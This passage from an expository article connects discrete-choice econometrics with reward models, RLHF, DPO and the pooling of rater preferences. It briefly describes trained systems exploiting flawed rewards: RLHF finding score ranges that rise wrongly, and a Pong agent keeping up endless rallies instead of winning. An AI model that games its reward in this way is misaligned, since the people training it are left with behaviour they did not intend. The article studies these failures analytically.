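Their own model, TasteNet-MNL, has the network produce the coefficients. From a person's traits $z$ it computes a taste for each attribute, and an ordinary linear utility does the rest:

$$V_i=\sum_k \beta_k(z;\,w)\,x_{ik},\qquad \beta_k(z;\,w)=-e^{-h_k(z;\,w)}.$$

Here $h_k$ is the network's raw output. The exponential makes the coefficients on time and cost negative for everybody, including people who were not in the data, so a negative value of time is impossible. Analysts can keep fixed coefficients in any part of the formula they trust. In the simulation with 14,000 choices, TasteNet-MNL predicted as well as the true formula and estimated people's values of time to within 0.3 percent. The researchers had specified only that people trade time against money and that the rate depends on their traits.

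Farrell, Liang and Misra use the same structure, with any economic model in place of the logit, and add a method for computing confidence intervals. An interval for something like the average value of time is hard to get right because a network's errors shrink slowly as the sample grows and carry over into any average of its estimates. Their method adds a correction for each person, based on the slope of the likelihood at her estimated parameters, which shows the direction in which her actual choice would move them. The slope is weighted according to how much information the data contain about people like her. The analyst trains the network on one part of the sample and computes the corrections on another. The interval is then valid under conditions that include enough variation in price and time for each kind of person. If everybody with a low income faced the same fare, for example, no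 network could estimate how strongly the fare affects their choices.

### Networks that respect the set of options

In the full network, the price of the train can enter the utility of the car directly, which theory does not expect. Alternative-specific networks, which Wang, Mo and Zhao proposed in 2020, rule this out with

$$V_i = G_i(x_i,\,\tilde z),$$

where $G_i$ sees only option $i$'s own attributes and $\tilde z$, a summary of the person's traits that another network computes. The price of this tidiness is IIA, with its trouble over red and blue buses.

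ResLogit, which Wong and Farooq published in 2021, takes the opposite course. It starts with the analyst's utilities for all options, $h^{(0)}=V$, and passes them through layers that each subtract a correction:

$$h^{(m)}=h^{(m-1)}-\ln\!\left(1+e^{\theta^{(m)}h^{(m-1)}}\right).$$

The final $h$ goes into the softmax. Each $\theta^{(m)}$ is a square table with a row and a column for every option, so the appeal of the blue bus can lower that of the red one. If every entry is zero, each layer subtracts the same constant from all options and the model reduces to the plain logit. The parameters in these tables also let the model fit context effects that people don't have.

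RUMnet, which Ali Aouad and Antoine Désir introduced in 2022, has networks supply the random part of utility as well. In simplified form it averages $K$ logits,

$$P(i)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{N(x_i,\,z,\,\epsilon_k(x_i),\,\nu_k(z))}}{\sum_j e^{N(x_j,\,z,\,\epsilon_k(x_j),\,\nu_k(z))}},$$

in which $\epsilon_k$ and $\nu_k$ are small networks that stand for one possible draw of the option's and the person's unobserved features. This is a mixed logit without an assumed shape for the distribution of tastes. It can come close to any random utility model, and so can handle the buses, but it has no coefficient for an economist to read.

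### Forcing the right signs

Haj Yahia, Mansour and Toledo (2023), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models*, impose economic sense without changing the network's design. They invent pairs of travellers who are identical except that one faces, say, a slightly longer train ride. The pairs need no recorded choices, because the researchers use them only to check that the probability $P$ of taking the train doesn't go up. If it does, the training loss grows:

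$$\text{loss}=-\sum_n \ln P_n(\text{chosen option})+w\sum_k\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{P(x_k+\Delta)-P(x_k)}{\Delta}\right).$$

The Swissmetro application used 18 such penalties, covering the effects of each option's time and cost on its own probability and on those of the other two. The invented travellers can also face times and prices outside the survey's range, where nothing constrains an ordinary network's predictions.

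Without the penalties, a full network gave negative values of time to between 25 and 31 percent of people, depending on the mode. The penalties cut that share to at most 0.1 percent and lowered accuracy on new choices by only one percentage point. The constrained network also did about as well on new data as on its training data, while the unconstrained one did much worse on new data. In alternative-specific networks, the penalties cut the share of negative values from between 4 and 6 percent to 1.5 percent or less.

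Even with the correct signs, a network can produce implausible values of time. In the constrained alternative-specific network, the median traveller valued an hour in the car at 107 francs, but the mean was 2,747 francs because a few people had cost slopes close to zero.

### One survey, many values of time

Three of these studies used the Swissmetro data, so the table compares their results. It gives each model's average log loss on held-out choices, where lower is better, and the value in francs of an hour on the Swissmetro. Haj Yahia's figures for networks are medians, and Han's are averages over people. Sifringer's models have one value of an hour for all three modes.

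| Study | Model | Log loss | Francs per hour | Negative values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sifringer and colleagues | Logit | 0.80 | 116 | none |
| | L-MNL | 0.61 | 64 | none |
| Han and colleagues | Simplest logit | 0.76 | 84 | none |
| | TasteNet-MNL | 0.65 | 106 | none |
| Haj Yahia and colleagues | Logit | 0.77 | 83 | none |
| | Full network | 0.68 | 15 | 31% |
| | Full network with penalties | 0.70 | 51 | 0.1% |
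| | Alternative-specific network | 0.72 | 42 | 6% |
| | The same with penalties | 0.73 | 47 | 1% |

The networks fit better than the logit in every study, which supports the claim that hand-written utilities miss something. But their estimates of the value of an hour range from 15 to 106 francs, a wider spread than among the logits. Learning more from the data lowered the estimate in two of the studies and raised it in the third.

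Some of the disagreement probably comes from how Han and colleagues handled scale. They set the cost coefficient to −1 so that the time coefficient could be read directly as money. That is harmless if the analyst estimates the scale of the noise, but their formula appears to keep the standard Gumbel noise as well, which fixes in advance how much a franc matters relative to everything unobserved. Sifringer and colleagues left the cost coefficient free, and their estimate of it went from −0.70 to −1.67 per hundred francs as their model improved. Their L-MNL and Han's TasteNet-MNL have nearly the same coefficient for time on the Swissmetro, about −1.77, and differ mainly in the cost coefficient they divide it by. Han's simulation couldn't have revealed the problem, because the true cost coefficient in it was −1.

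The gains in fit should be discounted too, because Han and colleagues split the choices at random. Each traveller made nine choices, so almost everyone in the test data was also in the training data. A network can use age, income, luggage and ticket to partly identify a traveller and predict that she will choose as she did before, which a logit with a handful of coefficients can't do.

### Negative values in New York

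General-purpose networks can give implausible estimates of how much people would pay to save time. *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (Villarraga and Daziano, 2025) studies 3,277 journeys to work in New York City by car, by transit, or on foot or bicycle. It uses graph networks, which let each person's score depend on the people they are connected to, here through where they live and work. A conditional logit gave a value of time of $12.64 an hour. A general-purpose graph network gave medians of −$9.03 for the car and −$2.61 for transit, so the typical commuter in that model would pay to travel more slowly.

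That network was also a bad model. It predicted 64 percent of choices correctly, against 73 percent for the logit, by a measure that weights the three modes equally. Wang's results are better evidence on this point because the negative values came from networks that beat the logit.

Villarraga and Daziano's alternative, Skip-GNN, splits utility into a private and a social part:

$$u = X\beta+Q\gamma+f(X,Q)+WA\theta .$$

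Here $X$ contains the attributes of the options, $Q$ contains the traits of the people, $f$ is a network with standardized output, $W$ records who is connected to whom, $A$ contains a learned description of each person, and $\theta$ contains the weights on each person's connections. A direct path from the inputs to the utility makes training more stable, and in this case nearly all the slopes had the right sign without any constraint. Accuracy rose to 78 percent. The median value of time was 12.12 dollars an hour for transit, close to the logit's figure, and 35.54 for the car. A variant that imposes IIA was less than one point less accurate and gave 19.72 for the car. Both networks were well behaved, but the first network's estimate of what drivers would pay to save an hour was 80 percent higher.

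The researchers also added random noise during training and saved many versions of the network along the way, to see how much plausible versions differ. In a simpler test with two options, the general-purpose network's 95 percent intervals were entirely below zero for some commuters. In Skip-GNN, the intervals of people with negative medians also included positive values. This check is useful, but Villarraga and Daziano leave open whether such intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

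### A common framework, and a model of what else changes

Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, showed that several of these designs are cases of one equation. With $s$ for a person's traits,

$$V_i = g_{i0}(s)+\sum_m g_{im}(s)\,x_{im}.$$

The model is L-MNL if only the constant $g_{i0}$ is learned and the slopes are ordinary coefficients, and TasteNet-MNL if the slopes are learned too. The functions can be neural networks or boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones.

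The framework addresses a weakness of the mixed logit, which describes how tastes vary across a population but can predict only the average taste for a new person. Salvadé and Hillel simulated 10,000 people who made ten choices each, then predicted the constants of 2,000 new people from their traits. The average error was 0.037 with a neural network and 0.043 with trees, compared with 0.112 for a mixed logit with normally distributed constants.

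On real choices, the neural versions were not always the best. On the Swissmetro data, boosted trees for both constants and slopes had a log loss of 0.61, compared with 0.67 for the network equivalent of TasteNet-MNL and 0.78 for the equivalent of L-MNL. The benchmark logit scored 0.85, but it had no information about the travellers, so its gap to the others reflects both their flexibility and that extra information. Han's most detailed logit, which combined every trait with every attribute by hand, had reached 0.70 on the same survey. On 81,086 actual trips in London, the network versions scored 0.69 and 0.71, while the best model, at 0.67, used trees for the constants and for curved effects of time and cost. When predicting the number of depressive symptoms in a European health survey, all the models were off by about 1.4 symptoms.

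Salvadé and Hillel enforce signs by replacing any slope of the wrong sign with zero, and found that this pushed some slopes towards zero for most people. Anyone whose cost slope is zero has an infinite value of time. TasteNet-MNL's exponential never reaches zero, but it can come close enough to produce a very large value of time.

All of these models treat a person's traits as separate inputs, which can mislead a planner, as Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling*. Suppose a city wants to know how rising incomes would change travel. In an ordinary logit, or in any of the networks above, the analyst raises income and leaves car ownership unchanged, even though people with more money are more likely to own cars. Yun and colleagues learn the choice model together with a graph of arrows among the traits, such as one from income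 to car ownership. To simulate a change, they raise income, follow the arrows to update car ownership and whatever depends on it, and then recompute the utilities. They leave the choice out of the graph because exactly one option is chosen each time, which would by itself create arrows that reflect no behaviour.

The model predicted about as well as a logit and standard machine-learning methods on a Seoul survey and the London data, but it gave different forecasts of how people would switch between travel modes. Predictive fit therefore can't show which forecasts are better. The arrows in the model's causal graph come from observational data, and a graph that matches the correlations can still have an arrow pointing the wrong way. Econometricians' worry about whether such a model holds under new conditions remains, although the analyst can at least inspect the assumed chain of effects and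 dispute it.

### Could these designs score chatbot answers?

These studies dealt with trips, votes and symptoms, and none trained a reward model. The usual reward model is close to an alternative-specific network, since one network scores each response separately and a softmax compares the scores, but it has no part that an economist could interpret.

Adding an interpretable part to the utility function is harder for text than for trips. An L-MNL for chatbot answers might have a coefficient for length and a network for everything else, but L-MNL requires the two parts to have separate inputs, and the network's input is the whole answer, which includes its length. A TasteNet-style model would need a list of attributes, such as accuracy, politeness and length, and some facts about each rater. A language model could grade the answers on these attributes, and the logit could then estimate how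 much raters care about each one. The coefficients would be readable, but they would be affected by grading mistakes and by any attributes missing from the list.

Haj Yahia's penalty would transfer most easily, because it needs neither a list of attributes nor additional raters. A developer could take an answer, insert a factual error, and penalize the reward model whenever the damaged version scores higher. Irregular slopes also matter more for reward models than in transport. A planner evaluates a choice model at the fares she is considering, and may never use the range where it predicts that people drive more because driving costs more. RLHF trains the language model to produce the answers that score highest, so if the reward model's score rises in some range where it should fall, training will tend to find that range.

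## A plain logit score for training language models

Engineers who train language models mostly do without the interpretable parts that choice modellers try to preserve. They use a reward model's score only to steer a language model towards responses that people prefer.

### From pairs of answers to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of the method that developers still follow. A team at OpenAI wanted a language model to write better summaries of Reddit posts. The team collected 64,832 comparisons, in each of which a paid rater picked the better of two summaries of the same post. The team then took a language model that could already write summaries and added a linear layer, which turns the network's internal description of a text into a single number.

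For a post $x$ and a summary $y$, call that number $r(x,y)$. If the rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the training loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with a minus sign.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the network describes a text with two numbers instead of the usual thousands. It describes answer A as (1, 0.5) and answer B as (0.4, 1), and the linear layer has weights of 0.2 and 0.6. A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.68. A rater prefers A. The model had given that outcome a probability of σ(0.50 − 0.68) = 0.455, so the loss is −ln 0.455, or 0.79. One step of training changes the weights $w$ to

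$$w+\eta\,(1-p)\,(h_A-h_B),$$

where $h$ is the network's description of an answer, $p$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta=1$ the weights become 0.53 and 0.33. A now scores 0.69 and B 0.54, so the probability of the rater's choice rises to 0.54 and the loss falls to 0.62. The factor $1-p$ makes the step large when the model had given the rater's choice a low probability. In a real reward model, training also adjusts the network underneath, which changes how it describes texts.

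In economists' terms, the linear layer is a conditional logit, with $h$ as the attributes and $w$ as the tastes. But the network learns the attributes, and they change during training, so a single weight has no stable meaning.

Three years earlier, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had used the same loss to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and the score of a clip was the sum of its rewards at each moment. The researchers changed the plain logit in one respect, by assuming that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time:

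$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=0.9\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)+0.05.$$

Raters sometimes pick the wrong clip even when the other is obviously better. Under the plain logit, such a mistake on a pair whose scores differ by 10 adds 10 to the loss, and training would distort the scores to reduce that loss. With the correction, a mistake adds at most 3.

### Training against the score

In the next stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from each score:

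$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\tau\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. The weight $\tau$, which most papers write as $\beta$, sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a response scores 2 and the model has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to write it. With $\tau=0.2$, the penalty is 0.2 × ln 20, or about 0.6, which leaves a penalized score of 1.4.

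Averaged over responses, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Stiennon and colleagues use it to keep the model from settling on a single way of answering and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the preference rate by about five points, but people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time. Because the experiment compared human feedback with imitation, and not the plain logit with a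 richer choice model, it shows that a logit can make good use of human comparisons but leaves open whether another model would have made better use of them.

The penalized objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\tau}.$$

This is another logit, whose options are all the responses the model could write, each with utility $r/\tau+\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The sum $Z(x)$ has too many terms to compute. Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the number of possible 100-token responses has more than 500 digits. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the solution by sampling responses.

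### How DPO avoids the reward model

Direct preference optimization needs neither $Z(x)$ nor a separate reward model. Taking logarithms of the exact solution and solving for the reward gives, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write it out,

$$r(x,y)=\tau\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\ln Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the prompt but is the same for every response to it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so the term cancels:

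$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\tau\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\tau\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

DPO puts this difference into the reward-model loss and replaces $\pi^*$ with the language model being trained. The developer then fits the language model to the comparisons directly, as if it were the reward model.

A made-up prompt with only three possible answers, and $\tau=1$, shows the cancellation.

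| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best probability | Log of best over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.784 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.173 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.20 | −1 | 0.042 | −1.55 |

Here $Z$ is 1.73 and its logarithm is 0.55. Every figure in the last column is 0.55 below the reward, so the figures for any two answers differ by the same amount as their rewards.

The cancellation follows from IIA, the same property that makes the logit model wrongly predict that car drivers will switch to red buses. Here it lets a developer ignore all the other texts the model could have written.

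DPO and RLHF don't always produce the same model, however. DPO assumes that the model has the form of the exact solution to the penalized objective, but doesn't enforce it. Zeng and colleagues repeat an example in which the reference model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the only comparison favours A over B. RLHF learns to always answer A. DPO reaches its lowest loss once the probability of B is zero, however the rest is split between A and C, even though no rater has seen C. In a test on dialogues with GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF beat DPO 42 percent of the time, lost 30 percent and tied the rest. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning seems necessary to get the most from a model. One test with an AI judge is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the example gives a good reason to worry about DPO when the comparisons cover few kinds of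 response.

The logistic loss also doesn't limit the gap between two scores when raters are unanimous. If everyone prefers A to B, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Identity preference optimization, a variant, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that is lowest when the gap is 1. Raheja and Pochhi describe it as a remedy for DPO's tendency to overfit such data.

### Where engineers got the formula

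In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues write that their loss follows the Bradley–Terry model and is a special case of a choice rule from two psychologists, Luce and Roger Shepard. They compare the scores to Elo ratings, which predict the results of chess games from differences in points. They cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 article, a 1957 article by Shepard, and books by Luce and Elo, but not McFadden or any other econometric work on choice.

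Stiennon and colleagues credit "learning to rank", a branch of machine learning that orders search results, often using data on which links people click. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, extended the approach from writing summaries to following a wide range of instructions.

Economists and engineers therefore each took the reward model's formula from an older literature in psychology and statistics, and later writers made the connection between the two fields. Zeng and colleagues, for example, now teach RLHF as an application of discrete choice in their tutorial, and mention that discrete choice is also used in urban transport. Because engineers did not get the formula from economics, they got it without most of what economists had built around it, such as nests, varied tastes and money values.

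### Bus engines and taxi drivers

Economics and machine learning had already arrived at the same softmax separately once before, in the study of choices that unfold over time. In 1987 John Rust extended McFadden's logit to such choices, using the decisions of a bus depot in Madison, Wisconsin, about when to replace its engines. Replacing an engine is costly now but makes a breakdown later less likely. In Rust's model, a person in situation $s$ gives each action $a$ a value that includes its consequences,

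$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\delta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}\Big],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\delta$ is the weight on the future, and $s'$ is the next situation. The person then adds a Gumbel error to each $Q$ and takes the action with the highest total, so the choice probabilities are a softmax of $Q$. The logarithm of the sum is the score of the composite rival in the logit derivation. It gives the value of next period's choice before the errors are known.

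Machine-learning researchers reached this point about twenty years later while working on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from watching an expert act. Many patterns of behaviour can match what the expert did on average, so in 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the matching pattern with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness that is greatest when all actions are equally likely. The solution is again a softmax. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues' model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes not used to estimate it.

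That version treated random outcomes as if the driver had chosen them, which biased the model towards risky actions. A 2010 version removed the bias and was almost the same as Rust's model. Its reward weights change in proportion to the difference between what the expert did and what the model predicted, as the two weights did in the worked example above.

Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the two models are equivalent if the Gumbel errors have mean zero and scale one and the entropy bonus has a weight of one. Suppose two actions have values of 1 and 0. In the economist's version, a person who sees the errors and picks the action with the higher sum of value and error gets ln(*e* + 1), or 1.31, on average. In the engineer's version, the agent takes the first action 73 percent of the time, so its average reward is 0.73, and an entropy bonus of 0.58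 brings the total to 1.31 as well. The two versions give the same choice probabilities in every situation, so nobody can tell them apart from a record of situations and choices.

The two fields still explain randomness differently. Economists attribute it to reasons the analyst can't see, while in inverse reinforcement learning the agent benefits from acting unpredictably. Rawat and Rust see no obvious reason why a person would. They point to a 2015 model by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which a softmax arises because finding out which option is best takes effort.

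The entropy version suits language models because developers add the bonus themselves. If the reference model were uniform, giving every response the same probability, the penalty in RLHF would be an entropy bonus plus a constant. RLHF's second stage is therefore close to Ziebart's problem, but with a reference model that isn't uniform. Zeng and colleagues also show that, with a uniform reference model, fitting the usual reward model is inverse reinforcement learning with only two possible actions.

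Recent papers use the equivalence in both directions. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) states it under the same conditions. Its method trains one neural network for $Q$ and another for the expected value of the future, so the analyst doesn't have to model how one situation leads to the next. To determine the reward, it uses an assumption from economics that the payoff of one action is known in every situation. In the other direction, Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt estimated economic models with a reinforcement learning technique that learns from observed steps between situations.

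Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues that comes close to a reward model for text. The researchers used neural networks to process the text of fiction sold one episode at a time, and estimated how much readers gain from continuing. They set the utility of quitting to zero, which separates the pleasure of the current episode from the expectation of later ones. They then simulated different paywalls with the fitted model and found that publishers would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

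### Why one plain score may be enough

Training a language model requires less of a utility function than valuing a bus lane does. The developer only needs to know which responses to a prompt are better and roughly by how much. The GRPO algorithm, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2 and 6 become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and so do scores of 15, 25 and 65. This removes the level and scale of utility, which a logit can't determine, before they can affect training.

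Pairwise comparisons are also cheap to collect. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare two clips, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward would be hard to write by hand. They also found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. In a separate test on simulated robots, reward models fitted to comparisons did much better than models fitted to the true scores, but on Atari games neither was consistently better.

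A model can give any text a single score, so researchers don't have to list and measure its attributes first. Stiennon and colleagues trained their models only on Reddit posts, and the models wrote summaries of news articles almost as good as the human-written ones.

A developer can also collect more comparisons to address the economists' complaint that a fitted utility may fail in new conditions. In one test, Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training. An agent playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training largely prevents this, because raters see new behaviour as it appears. Developers can do this because a language model can produce its new responses at any time, whereas McFadden could not ask commuters about trips on BART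 before it opened.

A flexible network also removes much of the harm from a wrong formula, such as the missing combinations of traits that spoiled the logits in Han's simulation. For pairs, it hardly matters whether the errors are Gumbel or normal, since the two curves, suitably scaled, never differ by more than about one percentage point. But even a flexible score cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pooling comparisons from different people can produce such a cycle.

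Pooling is easier to defend when raters apply somebody else's standard. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement, trained raters to apply that definition, and checked the results. Raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Disagreement there looks more like measurement error than a difference in taste. Pooling is harder to defend for a chatbot that answers the public, because members of the public have no common instructions.

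*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the Bradley–Terry forms "a useful approximation of human preferences" that often works well. That is a fair summary of the evidence, which consists mainly of successful systems, with few direct tests against other choice models.

### What developers train on in 2026

In their October 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues still describe the standard process as training a model to imitate good answers, fitting a reward model to comparisons, and then applying reinforcement learning. Developers use preference data partly because it usually costs less than expert-written answers. A language model can judge the pairs instead of human raters, which changes the source of the labels but not the loss. SPIN needs no judgements. It pairs each expert-written answer with one from the model in training and counts the expert's as the winner.

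For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so the reward model is unnecessary. DeepSeek tested R1's code on cases from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. One reproduction of R1 gave 1 point for the correct format and −1 otherwise, then 2 points for an answer that fully matched the known solution, −1.5 for a partial mismatch and −2 for a missing or unreadable answer. Such a reward doesn't describe anyone's preferences, so it needs no model of choice.

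Rewards of this kind leave out whatever the program doesn't check. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero on them alone, and it wrote poorly, sometimes mixing several languages in one answer. For R1, DeepSeek used checkable rewards in the early stages and finished with example answers and preference data to improve the writing.

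## Does one utility function for everyone give the wrong answer?

A developer who fits one score to many raters' comparisons assumes that the raters want the same things and that their disagreements are noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the standard model makes this assumption implicitly, although raters differ in expertise, attention and values. Economists usually handle such differences with the mixed logit, which uses random coefficients to let tastes vary between people. Most reward models have no random coefficients, but some recent papers describe the problem as an economist would. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each rater a separate utility with Gumbel noise, citing McFadden, and treats the reward model as one score fitted to the raters' average choice probabilities.

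### A mild majority and a strong minority

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show with a tiny example that the single score can favour the wrong option. Suppose a chatbot could start adding jokes to its answers. For 70 percent of users this is worth 1 unit of utility, and for the other 30 percent it is worth −3. Plain answers are worth 0 to everybody. The average utility of the jokes is

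$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-3)=-0.2,$$

so on average they make users worse off.

Now let each user compare the two kinds of answer, with choices that follow a Bradley–Terry model of her own. People in the larger group pick the jokes with probability σ(1), or 0.731, and people in the smaller group with probability σ(−3), or 0.047. The pooled rate is

$$0.7\times 0.731+0.3\times 0.047=0.526.$$

A single score fitted to these choices has to reproduce that rate, so it is ln(0.526/0.474), or about 0.10. Because the score is positive, RLHF would train the chatbot to tell jokes.

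More data can't correct the error, because the fit already matches the pooled rate exactly. Stronger preferences don't correct it either. If the smaller group lost 100 units of utility instead of 3, average utility would fall to −29.3, but the pooled rate would fall only to 0.512, because that group's rate of choosing the option can't go below zero.

### Why pooling discounts strong preferences

Aouad and colleagues also work out whose preferences the pooled fit favours. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with a list of weights $\beta$ for each person, and that the differences $X$ between the features of compared answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights then point in the direction of

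$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big],\qquad w(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[p(1-p)\big],\qquad p=\sigma(X\cdot\beta),$$

where $p$ is the probability that this person prefers the first answer. The quantity $p(1-p)$ is the variance of her choice. It is 0.25 when she is undecided and close to zero when she is sure. On a pair where her utilities differ by 1 it is 0.197, and on a pair where they differ by 3 it is 0.045. A person who cares three times as much therefore gets less than a quarter of the weight on such pairs.

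This matters even when the population is evenly split. Suppose answers vary in detail and humour. Half the raters put a weight of 2 on detail and −1 on humour, and the other half put 0 on detail and 1 on humour. The average weights are 1 and 0, so humour should get no weight. But the raters who like humour have weaker preferences overall, so their choices are noisier and count for more in the pooled fit. If the differences in detail and humour are independent with variance 1, the pooled fit gives humour about 23 percent as much weight as detail.

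### Counting choices instead of fitting probabilities

The remedy that Aouad and colleagues propose, the sign estimator, keeps the single score but changes the loss. Let $Y$ be 1 if the rater chose the first answer and 0 if she chose the second. The new loss is the average of

$$-(2Y-1)\,\text{sign}\big(u(x_1)-u(x_2)\big),$$

so the best score $u$ is the one that agrees with as many recorded choices as possible. The size of the gap between two scores no longer matters.

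This gives the right order if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Take two answers with the same average utility. Under symmetry, people who prefer the first by some amount balance people who prefer the second by the same amount, and because σ(d) and σ(−d) add up to 1, the pooled choice rate is exactly one half. If the first answer's average utility rises, everyone becomes more likely to choose it. So an answer wins more than half its comparisons with another exactly when its average utility is higher. The assumption holds for the mixed logit with normally distributed tastes, the version economists use most. It also holds in the detail-and-humour example, where the logistic loss goes wrong.

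The sign estimator fails for the jokes. Their average utility is −0.2, with 70 percent of users at 1.0 and 30 percent at −3.0. Users still pick the jokes 52.6 percent of the time, so the sign estimator ranks them first too. This limits the method a good deal, because critics of pooling worry most about small groups with a lot at stake.

The loss is also hard to train on because it changes in jumps and has no slope to follow. Aouad and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that they sharpen as training goes on. Their bound on the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, whereas the error of a correctly specified logit shrinks with the square root. A thousand times more data would cut the bound by a factor of 10 and the logit's error by a factor of about 32.

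They tested the estimator on 200 simulated people, each created by prompting GPT-4o-mini with a real person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions. The model gave the probability that each simulated person would prefer one response to another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. The researchers fitted 2,880 weights to each simulated person and treated the average weights as the truth. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true weights was 63 degrees for the usual method and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The usual method ranked 12 percent of pairs differently from the true average, compared with 8 percent for the sign estimator.

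The simulated tastes were not designed to be symmetric, so the result suggests that the method tolerates some departure from its assumption. But pooling probably explains only part of the usual method's 63-degree error. When the researchers doubled the spread of tastes relative to the average, that error rose by less than 3 degrees, so much of it may come from estimating 2,880 weights. The simulated people were also versions of one language model, and their tastes may vary less, or differently, than those of the people they imitate.

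### Pooling as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that scores fitted to comparisons pooled across people rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by the average share of comparisons each wins against the others. The result holds if the pairs are drawn uniformly at random and the score can take any value for each answer.

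An answer that nobody ranks first can change which answer has the highest Borda count. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and all of them choose without error. A beats B and C 60 percent of the time each, so its Borda count, taken as its average win rate, is 0.60. B beats A 40 percent of the time and always beats C, so its count is 0.70. The fitted score therefore puts B first. Without C in the data, it would put A first, because most raters prefer A to B. Each rater's choices satisfy the logit's independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the ranking fitted to a mixed group can change with the other answers in the data.

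The rule also gives raters a reason to lie about their rankings. If the 60 percent claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, B's count would drop to 0.40 and A would win. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, think this matters less for language models, where the possible answers are endless and the result is a score for every answer instead of one winner. They cite work on a simpler learning problem in which about 10 percent of raters had to coordinate to change the model substantially.

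Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is also its average percentile across people's rankings of all the answers. A person's top answer contributes the same amount whether it would change her life or is only slightly better than the rest. Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from poorer families. A few need it to afford college. Telling everyone about the grant has the higher average utility, but the fitted score favours leaving it out.

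The same paper gives a condition under which pooling does no harm. If the differences between people act like noise that is independent across answers and has the same distribution for each one, the fitted score ranks answers by average utility, except when the noise distribution is unusual. This condition may roughly hold for the Reddit summaries, but it clearly fails for the Pell Grant example, where people disagree far more about one answer than about the others.

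### When everybody agrees and the fit reverses them

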